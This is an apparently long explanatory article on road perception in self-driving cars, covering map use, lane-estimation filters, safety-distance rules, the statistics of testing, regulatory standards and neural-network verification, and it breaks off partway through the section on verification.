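Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for such maps. The company treats the map as one more input alongside the sensors, and finds it most helpful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. The map also frees computing power for anything new, such as a sudden detour. However, Waymo has to survey an area before it can open a service there. For its planned launch in Germany, Waymo was to begin by mapping the city's streets and testing with specialist drivers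 at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

### When the map is out of date

In 2009, Huang and colleagues at MIT accepted stored maps for lane connections and rough positions but rejected them for detailed geometry. They compared detailed maps to an older proposal to bury magnets under the road for cars to follow. With magnets, driverless cars would follow one set of lane positions and human drivers another, which becomes dangerous when somebody changes only one. They thought a detailed map could become outdated in much the same way. They also pointed to accidents in which people had trusted satellite navigation over their own senses.

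How often a car encounters an outdated part of its map depends on how quickly streets change and how often the map is checked. If one street segment in 1,000 changes each week and a company surveys every segment once every ten weeks, the average map entry is five weeks old and about 0.5% of entries are wrong. A trip over 100 segments then has a 39% chance of crossing at least one with a wrong entry. If the company's own cars check every segment daily, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

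The numbers are invented, but they show why a large fleet can rely on detailed maps more safely than a university with one car. Waymo says an AI-driven system continuously updates its maps. Zhao and colleagues describe the same shift across the field, from fixed maps towards online updating and change detection.

The software can detect a change in the road by predicting from the map what the sensors should pick up at the car's position and comparing that with what they do pick up. A missing line is weak evidence of a change, because traffic may be hiding it. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a line has moved. If it has moved, the comparison shows a mismatch 90% of the time, and if it has not, 2% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each mismatch multiplies the odds of a change by 0.90/0.02, or 45. One mismatch raises the probability from 0.1% to about 4%, a mismatch from a second car raises it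 to 67%, and one from a third car raises it to 99%.

This works only if the cars' errors are independent, but snow or a row of parked lorries could hide the line from all three. A trained detector that has memorised the street may also reproduce the old layout and so appear to confirm the old map.

The first car to arrive also has no earlier reports to confirm what it detects. If its software waits for confirmation, the car follows the old layout, which has a 4% chance of being wrong. That chance is far too high to ignore where the lane might now carry oncoming traffic, just as a 10% chance of deep water should stop a car.

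Waymo describes the map as one input among several, so the sensors must be able to overrule it. Waymo thereby concedes much of the MIT team's argument, but the two still differ on detailed geometry. Detailed maps suit a taxi company whose cars pass the same corner every hour much better than they suit a private car on a country road that no other mapping vehicle has used for a month.

### Navigation maps and satellite images as hints

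A less demanding option is to give a trained network rough prior information, such as a navigation map, and let the network learn how much to rely on that information. In *D2HDMap*, Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested this at Nissan with drivelines, the lines that vehicles follow along each lane. Drivelines leave out painted markings and kerbs, so they are easier to create and update than a full HD map. The software draws them into a top-down image of the area around the car, and the network uses that image to set up its queries, the slots that become map elements.

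On new streets in nuScenes, the model scored 44.8 mAP with drivelines and 37.8 when the researchers withheld them during the test. Detection of lane dividers improved most, from 35.4 to 48.6. Detection of pedestrian crossings did not improve, probably because they run across the lanes.

The drivelines came from the dataset's own map, so they were up to date and in the right place. Shon and colleagues then added random errors to the car's position and heading.

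| Typical size of the error | Score with drivelines (mAP) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| 0.5 m | 38.8 |
| 1 m | 36.0 |
| 2 m | 31.8 |
| 2.5 degrees | 37.3 |

With a typical position error of 1 m, the model does worse than it did with no drivelines and an exact position. A heading error of 2.5 degrees, which displaces a line 30 m ahead by 1.3 m, is about as harmful. The comparison slightly overstates the harm from misplaced drivelines, because the same errors also disturb the model's memory of its earlier predictions. Even so, an error of half a metre removes most of the drivelines' benefit. These scores come from a version trained to cope with position errors. Without that training, an error of 1 m lowered the score to 32.2.

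With a richer map, the network scored much higher but lost much more when the map was removed. It scored 80.7 when given the dividers, crossings and road boundaries themselves, but only 38.4 without them. Shon and colleagues suspect that it had learned to copy the answers from the map. Such a network would also copy an outdated map, though they did not test this here. They also tried drivelines on Argoverse 2, but their paper's text and table give different scores for that dataset.

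Better image processing can help as much as the hint does. MapLightning, which uses no stored map, scored 45.8 on the same nuScenes split. Combining the two might help more than either alone.

In *Driver2Map*, Yin, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined a navigation map, which shows how roads connect, with a satellite image, which shows finer detail. Their model scored 62.9 mAP with both, 60.2 with only the satellite image and 59.7 with only the navigation map. The best competing camera-only model scored 59.1. These results come from the original nuScenes split, which tests models on familiar streets, so they cannot be compared with Shon and colleagues' figures. They probably also understate how much a map helps on new streets, because a map helps less where the network has already learned the layout.

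The additional sources also introduce errors. Maps from different providers do not line up, so Yin and colleagues matched 50 landmarks by hand in each region and trained part of the network to correct the remaining misalignment. In one of their examples, a competing model drew a lane line in the wrong place, probably because of an error in the navigation map. Another competing model, which used satellite images, missed part of the same line in a shadow.

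### Fitting a clothoid to detections in snow

Engineers can also leave detection to one component and apply hand-coded geometry to its output. In their 2026 thesis with Volvo's truck division, Elster and Henrysson built a filter that does this for roads where snow hides the markings. They describe its inputs as preprocessed camera and radar signals, most of which arrive as clothoids with a confidence score. The filter uses only these signals, so it would work the same way whether a trained network or a hand-written program produced them.

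The filter models the road ahead as five connected clothoids, each normally 40 m long. It corrects them with detected lane lines, road edges and barriers, with map data, and with the tracks of other vehicles. To use a track, the software fits a clothoid to that vehicle's past positions and works out which lane the vehicle is in. On a highway, it identified the correct lane more than 99% of the time.

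Each source has an assumed uncertainty, which the two engineers tuned by hand. For a lane line it is

$$\sigma = \frac{0.1 + 0.00012\,p^2}{c^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in metres, $p$ is the distance ahead and $c$ is the detector's confidence. At 50 m, a line detected with full confidence has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and one detected with a confidence of 0.5 has 1.6 m. Map data at that distance has 3.3 m. A Kalman filter weights a measurement by $1/\sigma^2$, so the clear line counts about 68 times as much as the map, but the faint one only about four times as much. As snow covers the paint, the filter shifts its weight towards the map without a separate rule for snow.

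The filter also rejects measurements that differ too much from its prediction. Suppose the prediction and the measurement of a line's sideways position have standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m, which combine to 0.5 m. Under Elster and Henrysson's limit, the filter would reject a single measurement like this if it differed from the prediction by more than about 1.1 m. On highways, this test often removes the tracks of vehicles that change lanes or take an exit.

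A similar test compares the map with the estimated centreline and discards the map if it lies too far to one side or bends differently. This is a simple form of change detection, but it uses the current estimate as its reference. If snow has already made that estimate wrong, the filter can discard a correct map.

On the highway, the error with all sources stayed below 0.7 m even at 150 m ahead. The map and the other vehicles made almost no difference up to 50 m and a growing difference beyond that. The four tests on snowy country roads had less consistent results:

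| Evidence available | Error in the centreline |
|---|---|
| Left line mostly visible, little map data, no other vehicles | Several metres at long range |
| Left line mostly visible, more map data, some other vehicles | Below 2 m out to 150 m |
| Lines and edges almost covered, no map data, no other vehicles | Over 1 m beside the car, several metres further ahead |
| Left line often visible, map data for the second half | Below 2 m out to 150 m |

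In the third test, the error beside the car exceeds the 75 cm the car has to spare on each side in a 3.5 m lane. A clothoid can bridge a gap in the evidence only if there is evidence on both sides of the gap.

Elster and Henrysson had no surveyed road to compare with, so these figures are not true errors. They reconstructed the centreline from the car's motion and the detected lane lines, and they say the results measure consistency with that reconstruction, which is least reliable in snow. The filter assumes flat ground and a single road with no forks or junctions, so it cannot represent a motorway exit as a second valid path.

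### Safe distances and the lane they are measured in

Written rules can also govern what the car does with its estimate of the road. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving. One of them gives the smallest safe gap behind another vehicle in the same lane:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

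The formula covers a bad case. The car in front, at speed $v_f$, brakes as hard as it can, at $B$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b$. With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ equal to 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the gap is

$$15 + 0.25 + 96.1 - 56.25 \approx 55 \text{ m}$$

If the gap is smaller than this, the rear car must brake. The developers proved that if all road users follow the rules, they will not collide. Engineers can inspect the formula, and a regulator could argue about the values in it. Lowering $b$ from 5 to 4 m/s², for instance, increases the required gap to 79 m.

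The guarantee applies to the real road only if the car has measured the road correctly. Suppose the two cars are on a bend with a 500 m radius, but the rear car's software still estimates that the road is straight. 55 m ahead, the true lane has curved $55^2/(2 \times 500) = 3$ m to the side. The front car is in the middle of that lane, but the software places it in the neighbouring one, where this rule does not apply.

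As the rear car closes in, the front car's apparent sideways offset shrinks. Software that assigns vehicles to lanes by their centres would reassign the front car to the right lane at a gap of about 42 m, when the rear car is already 13 m too close. The software applies the formula correctly throughout, but with the wrong curvature, which is one of the values a clothoid filter estimates.

Waymo also describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against the limits of physics and traffic law. The layer is partly learned, so the rules may be written while a learned model applies them to a scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the part of the main model that proposes trajectories also produces signals for validating them. To the extent that the check relies on the main model for lane geometry, it will repeat that model's mistakes.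 That autumn, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes despite this check.

### What four companies learn, map and write by hand

| Company | Learned | Stored | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Perception, prediction, local maps and proposed trajectories | HD map | Limits that each trajectory must respect |
| Tesla | Everything from camera images to driving actions, and part of the route choice | Navigation map | Unclear |
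| Mobileye | Perception | Maps built from data sent by customers' cars | RSS and the code that joins the modules |
| Wayve | Everything from sensor data to steering | No HD map | Unclear |

Waymo used to have separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. It has merged them into fewer, larger ones so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. One part of the current model combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, built on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones. The model also generates HD maps, so Waymo is probably doing less of its mapping by hand.

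Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, says the system builds a model of the car's surroundings from its cameras and uses neural networks to make decisions. It warns that the driver may have to intervene in construction zones and at complex intersections. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for the November 2026 version, which say Tesla trained a new image-processing network on millions of internet videos. Navigation at the start and end of a trip now follows routes learned from the fleet, and Tesla plans to extend this to the whole route. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, has said the system uses no HD maps.

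In *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*, Mobileye described a system of trained components joined by many lines of code, and asked whether a single network was sufficient or necessary. By 2025 the company had moved to advertising a "compound AI system" with end-to-end perception, according to a post on an investors' forum, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025). In this system, a network learns the whole perception task, but code written by engineers still connects it to the rest of the car.

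The entry for Wayve, a British company, has the least supporting evidence. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Wayve with Tesla and Waabi as a developer of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The company has long promoted its ability to drive without HD maps.

### One network or separate stages?

Elluswamy set out Tesla's reasons for using a single network in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), and in a post quoted in the blog article *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. One reason is that human judgement is hard to write down as rules. In Elluswamy's example, a large puddle covers the car's side of the road, and the oncoming lane is clear for a long way ahead. Most drivers would go round the puddle. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would forbid this, while a rule allowing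 it would have to specify how large the puddle and how clear the lane must be.

The other reason is that information can be lost between stages. Suppose a perception module gives a line a 55% chance of being solid and a 45% chance of being dashed, but passes only "solid" to the planner. The planner then can't take the uncertainty into account. Engineers could pass on the probabilities as well, but they would have to anticipate every kind of uncertainty that might matter.

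Training the whole system together also changes which perception errors it learns to avoid. The usual loss for a map model doesn't weight errors by how dangerous they are. If the loss instead measures driving quality, and its gradients pass back through the planner to the perception layers, training will reduce the errors that lead to bad driving.

There is little public evidence that this produces safer cars. Tesla says that its new image-processing network improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that the company gives no baseline. If the rate fell from one intervention per 100 miles to one per 2,500, the car would still need a driver, whereas a fall from one per 10,000 miles to one per 250,000 would be far more impressive.

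The main argument for separate stages is that engineers can check the intermediate results. If a car drifts out of its lane, they can look at the estimated lane to see whether perception or planning was at fault. They can also test the lane estimate on its own, which may take much less data, judging by a 2016 argument from Mobileye's founders. Tesla's Elluswamy concedes in his post that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

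Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. His judgement deserves weight because Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but the company also has a commercial interest in it. As Axios notes, the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. The mileage also does not show how much the architecture contributes to safety, since Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and HD maps too. A fair test would give both designs the same sensors and roads. The closest is the car-park contest in Michigan, in which the staged system did better, but it was far too small to support conclusions about robotaxis.

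The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points to EMMA, a Waymo research model that takes camera data and outputs trajectories, objects and elements of the road layout. The model Waymo described in 2025 makes a similar compromise. Its parts exchange learned features and are trained together end to end, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements, such as lanes, that developers can inspect and other software can check.

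The explicit lanes help only if the car uses them to drive. Tesla's new display, Reality View, shows a realistic moving picture of the street and the car's planned path. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) explains that a model with about a billion parameters generates this picture, while a separate three-billion-parameter model chooses the driving actions. Both models use the same image features, but the display could show a lane line correctly even if the driving model had ignored it.

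## How much testing would show that road perception is safe?

Nobody can tell how often a car will misread the road just from knowing whether it relies on a trained network, a map or written rules. The most direct test is to drive the car and count its failures. Serious failures are so rare that counting them takes hundreds of millions of miles, so developers also use simulation, recorded drives and written safety arguments.

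### Three divided by the number of miles

Suppose a car has the same small probability $p$ of failing in every mile, and that one mile's result does not affect the next. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

A clean record is compatible with many values of $p$. The usual 95% limit is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

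$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 clean miles, then, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the car fails less than about three times per 1,000 miles.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths for RAND, a US research organisation. Americans had suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so matching that rate would take

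$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years.

A car 20% safer than human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 9% chance of none. Each death also raises the distance required, to about 435 million miles after one and 578 million after two. Kalra and Paddock calculated that such a car would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers, which would take their 100-car fleet about 500 years.

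Testing for less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles because they happen more often. Showing that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury.

### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure, which assumes no deaths. However, at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not contribute to the crash, but a count of all fatal crashes, regardless of fault, has to include it. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths.

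Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers on similar streets would have had about 58. The count of three could be low by chance, and the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, but that would still be about 85% below the human figure.

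Single-vehicle crashes are more relevant to road geometry than the total, because a car that misjudges a kerb or the end of a lane may hit something without involving another vehicle. Waymo reports no single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 54 expected for human drivers. By the rule of three, the true average is probably below three, which is at least 94% lower than the human figure. This is good evidence that the cars rarely leave city streets by mistake, but the difference is not due to perception alone, because people also have such crashes when they are drunk or speeding.

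The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. It also includes almost no snow.

### Updates, new cities and repeated mistakes

The formula assumes that every mile tests the same system in the same conditions. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, makes this point in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

Software updates break the assumption that all the test miles come from the same system. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new driving software every four weeks, each version drives 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the version causes fewer than about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate in RAND's calculation. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. That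 is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but it can hide a new version that handles roadworks worse than the last one.

New cities cause a similar problem. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. Even if no one had died, those miles alone would only set an upper limit on the death rate of 35 per 100 million miles. Experience in Phoenix is relevant to Atlanta to the extent that the roads are alike, but the formula can't be used to work out how much weight to give it. Some map models score far lower on unfamiliar streets, which is a reason for caution about relying on experience from another city.

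Repeated drives past the same place also contain less information than their number suggests. If the results of $m$ drives at one site have a correlation of $r$, they are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent drives. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 passes through the same roadworks are worth about nine. Failures can cluster in the same way. When seven Waymos drove into closed lanes on May 18, they provided much less than seven independent pieces of evidence.

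### One wrong frame every 100 seconds

Developers can collect perception errors much faster by counting individual camera images, called frames. But testers can't judge safety well from the share of correct frames unless they also know how the errors are spread over time.

A lane detector that is right in 99.9% of frames and runs at ten frames a second gets one frame wrong every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. If the errors are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second, and a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 3 m before the next correct frame. A Kalman filter can reject a lane that suddenly jumps sideways for one frame, so the passenger probably wouldn't notice.

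If the same 36 errors come in a row, the car travels 108 m with a wrong estimate of its lane. A heading error of one degree over that distance would take it 1.9 m to the side, more than twice the 75 cm it typically has to spare. The filter may not help, because 36 consistent frames look like a real change in the road.

Errors tend to cluster, since the shadow or worn paint that causes one is still there in the next frame. Suppose each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The average run of errors then lasts ten frames, or one second, and a new run begins about every 17 minutes. About one run in 21 lasts at least three seconds, so a car with 99.9% frame accuracy still has a dangerously long error roughly every six hours.

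Experiments confirm that a model's scores on individual frames can be a poor guide to how well a car drives with it. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) compared benchmark scores with how far a simulated car strayed when it steered by each model's output. The car tended to steer worse with models that had better benchmark scores. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq and colleagues, 2020) found that tests on fixed images missed many dangerous errors that appeared once a steering network controlled a simulated car. A small steering error moves the car, which changes the next image and can lead to a larger error.

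### Scenario tests and simulation

Testers can create difficult situations rather than wait for them to occur. They can set up a faded line, a false lane or a row of cones with a wide gap on a test track, and repeat the scene in a simulator with hundreds of different gaps and sun angles.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont and colleagues (2020) searched a simulator for dangerous encounters with a pedestrian, then repeated a selection of the simulated cases on a track with a real car. About 60% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and more than 90% of the safe cases were also safe there. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing what to test. But the sample was small, and if even a few percent of the cases that pass in simulation fail in reality, a million simulated miles without a failure cannot replace the same distance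 on real roads.

Simulation can also recreate past crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo presents this as a way to estimate the software's effect on deaths before its cars have driven enough real miles to measure it.

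A good result in simulation shows that the car chooses good actions in the simulated scenes. The simulation tests road perception only if it also generates realistic camera images and laser readings, including the glare, dirt and worn paint that cause perception errors on real streets. If the simulator gives the planner a correct list of lanes, the car cannot misread them.

There is some evidence that simulated images can stand in for real ones. Haq and colleagues found that their steering networks made prediction errors of similar size on both. This finding supports using simulation to compare average errors, but it does not show that a simulator reproduces the rare images that make a network fail badly.

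### Replaying recorded drives

Recorded drives avoid the problem of unrealistic images. Developers can run new perception software on every frame an older car recorded and look for places where it detects a different road edge than the old software did. If the new version misses a kerb that the old one found, they can investigate before releasing it.

They can also replay moments when a safety driver took control and simulate what would have happened otherwise. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo used this method on about 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, and the simulations added 29 that the human drivers had probably prevented, which was more than half of the total.

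The recording stops being a faithful test once the simulated car leaves the original path. The cameras never recorded the view from half a metre further left, so software has to generate it. The developers must also guess how other drivers would have reacted. Replay is therefore better for finding the first perception error than for predicting where the car would have ended up.

### Sampling rare events more often

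A simulator can produce rare scenes far more often than they occur on the road, and the tester can then correct for this. The method, importance sampling, gives each failure a weight:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tests, $p(x_i)$ is how often scene $x_i$ occurs on real roads, $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the test, and $F(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

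Suppose worn paint combined with a low sun occurs in one mile in 10,000, and the tester includes it in half of 1,000 simulated miles. If the car fails 20 times, all in those conditions, each failure is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated rate is $20 \times 0.0002/1000$, or four failures per million miles. At that rate, ordinary driving would take 5 million miles to produce 20 failures.

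In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that matter most. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also ran a real car on a test track while a computer added virtual traffic around it. But their rare events were the actions of other drivers, which are easier to describe with a few numbers than the appearance of a half-erased lane line.

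The estimate is also only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If worn paint under a low sun occurs once in 1,000 miles instead of the assumed once in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The test also omits any scene the tester has not thought of, however common it is on the road.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock recommended accelerated tests, simulation, scenario tests and small pilot services. They warned that even all of these together might not establish safety before self-driving cars went on sale.

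### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, applies to road perception because a system can mistake a shadow for a kerb even when its camera works perfectly. Developers have to find the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk from known conditions, and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, judged against a target they choose themselves.

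ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for each component, check that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep monitoring the component after release. A team that wants to use a lane-detection network in snow would therefore have to show that its snow data are suitable. The document sets no minimum number of images or maximum error rate.

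UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which Sidley describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. For roadworks, the main claim might be that the car does not enter closed lanes. This depends on smaller claims, for instance that perception joins separated cones into a boundary and that the planner never crosses it. Track tests could support one of these and simulation another. A reviewer can point to a gap, such as cone tests conducted only in daylight. UL 4600 lists many hazards that the safety case must address, including perception errors and poor training data, but it has no pass mark for lane detection either.

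A footnote in the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, supporting the target with driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet the size of Waymo's, 4,488 vehicles, would have to drive round the clock for about nine months with no software changes.

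The EU regulation also requires the system to detect road markings and roadworks, and to recognise when the lane markings no longer meet its operating conditions. It sets no figure for how accurately the car must locate a lane, although it gives exact figures for some other tasks. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h.

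### Where the UN regulation stands

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Under the 1998 treaty, which the United States has joined, governments begin their own process for adopting the global regulation and can decline to adopt it if they explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

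UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 treaty, will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on July 30, and they have six months to object.

Both sets of rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Each manufacturer therefore has to justify the accuracy of its lane detection, rather than having a laboratory check it.

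Sidley notes that the draft rules would let regulators question the evidence by demanding audits, demonstrations or further tests. A June proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's coverage and limits. For road perception, that documentation should show whether a simulator produces realistic images or simply supplies the correct lanes.

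### Is a safety case enough?

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports safety cases but objects that the UN benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is too vague without objective criteria. Two companies could imagine different drivers and both claim to have matched them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and allow several methods without preferring any. Reviewers could examine those explanations, but two companies could still use different measures.

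The main argument for this flexibility is that no fixed list of test scenes can include every road, and a manufacturer could tune a car to the listed ones. A minimum set of perception tests alongside the safety case would avoid much of this trouble. China is already preparing national rules with more detailed provisions, according to the same UN session reports.

Consumer Reports also warns that a safety case could become paperwork that nobody outside the company checks. The danger is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates afterwards. In the EU, an approval authority has to verify the safety case with spot checks and tests before approving a vehicle. Consumer Reports wants independent review in the United States as well.

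Developers reply that demanding too much proof also causes deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But a slight improvement is hard to confirm, since showing a 20% lower death rate takes about 11 billion miles of driving. The developers' argument is much stronger for serious injuries on city streets, where Waymo's measured advantage is large, than for freeways, where the company has published no comparison.

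Consumer Reports also asks companies to publish the distance driven along with the number of incidents. For road perception, the number of times a car passed the hazard would be even more useful. Waymo could answer California's demand for evidence by showing that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes they pass. This would take about 30,000 independent passes without an entry, which is far more practical than hundreds of millions of miles without a death, but the count would have to restart whenever an update changed how the cars respond to cones.

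## Can a road-perception network be proved correct or made to catch its own errors?

Test drives cover only a sample of the roads a car will encounter. A mathematical proof could cover every image in a large set, including images no camera has taken. Without a proof, the car could still check its own perception while driving and react when something looks wrong. Researchers have made progress on both approaches, mostly with small networks, coarse images and simulated roads.

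### No definition of a lane in pixels

A proof needs a precise statement of what the software should do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) builds such statements from a condition on the input, a call to the network and a condition on the output. For a lane finder, the statement might be "if the image shows a lane line 1.5 m to the left, the network reports a line between 1.4 and 1.6 m to the left". The output condition is easy to write as mathematics, but the input condition would have to pick out every grid of pixel values that shows such a line, in any weather and with any amount of wear, and nobody knows how to write that.

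Breaking the concept into parts does not help define it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of a pedestrian defined by a head, a torso, arms and legs, each of which then needs its own definition in pixels. Similarly, "a strip of paint 10 cm wide" leaves "paint" undefined. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming the solution by hand. An engineer who had such a specification could use it as the lane detector instead of a network.

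Proofs about hand-coded vision have the same limit. A verifier could prove that the code of MIT's lane finder computes its filter formula correctly and always gives the highest score to points 1.83 m from a detected line. Both proofs would have held on the highway where a wide lane caused the software to fail, because the code ran as written.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the network. "No wheel crosses the road edge" is easy to state in metres, without reference to pixels. But proving it requires a model of how the road produces camera images, which is hard to build. Other researchers prove narrower properties of the network itself.

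### Bounding what a network can output

The usual compromise is to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the answer much. A network $f$ is locally robust at an image $x$ if

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \leq \delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed in any pixel and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable change in the output. An engineer might require that changing every pixel by up to 5% moves the reported lane line by no more than 10 cm.

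Even a small colour image of 84 by 28 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, so nobody can test every combination of changes. A verifier calculates with ranges instead. For example, suppose a single unit computes $\max(0, 2a - b)$, where $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Then $2a$ is between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest output is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the output lies in [0.5, 1.1] for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the network's final output.

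These ranges can be much wider than the truth, because the method ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose a second unit computes $\max(0, 2a)$, which lies in [0.8, 1.2], and the next layer subtracts it from the first. The $2a$ cancels, so the real result is $-b$, between −0.3 and −0.1. Subtracting the ranges gives −0.7 to 0.3. Over many layers, the range can grow to include dangerous outputs that the network never produces, so the verifier cannot prove the network safe. Methods such as CROWN reduce the problem by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of ranges. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges also helps.

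A network can be robust without being correct. For example, a network that reports a straight road for every image is perfectly robust. If a network misreads the original image, a robustness proof only shows that it will misread similar images too.

### Proofs for steering networks

Changing each pixel slightly is also a poor model of bad weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used simulated fog, night and low sun instead. For each point along a road, they rendered the same view in clear conditions and in, say, fog, then blended the two:

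$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \leq s \leq 1$$

The verifier then had to handle one unknown number, the strength $s$, instead of thousands of pixels. It split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the network's steering on each.

To decide how much steering error is too much, the team calculated how far a steady error of $\Delta$ radians moves the car sideways in $T$ seconds:

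$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta$$

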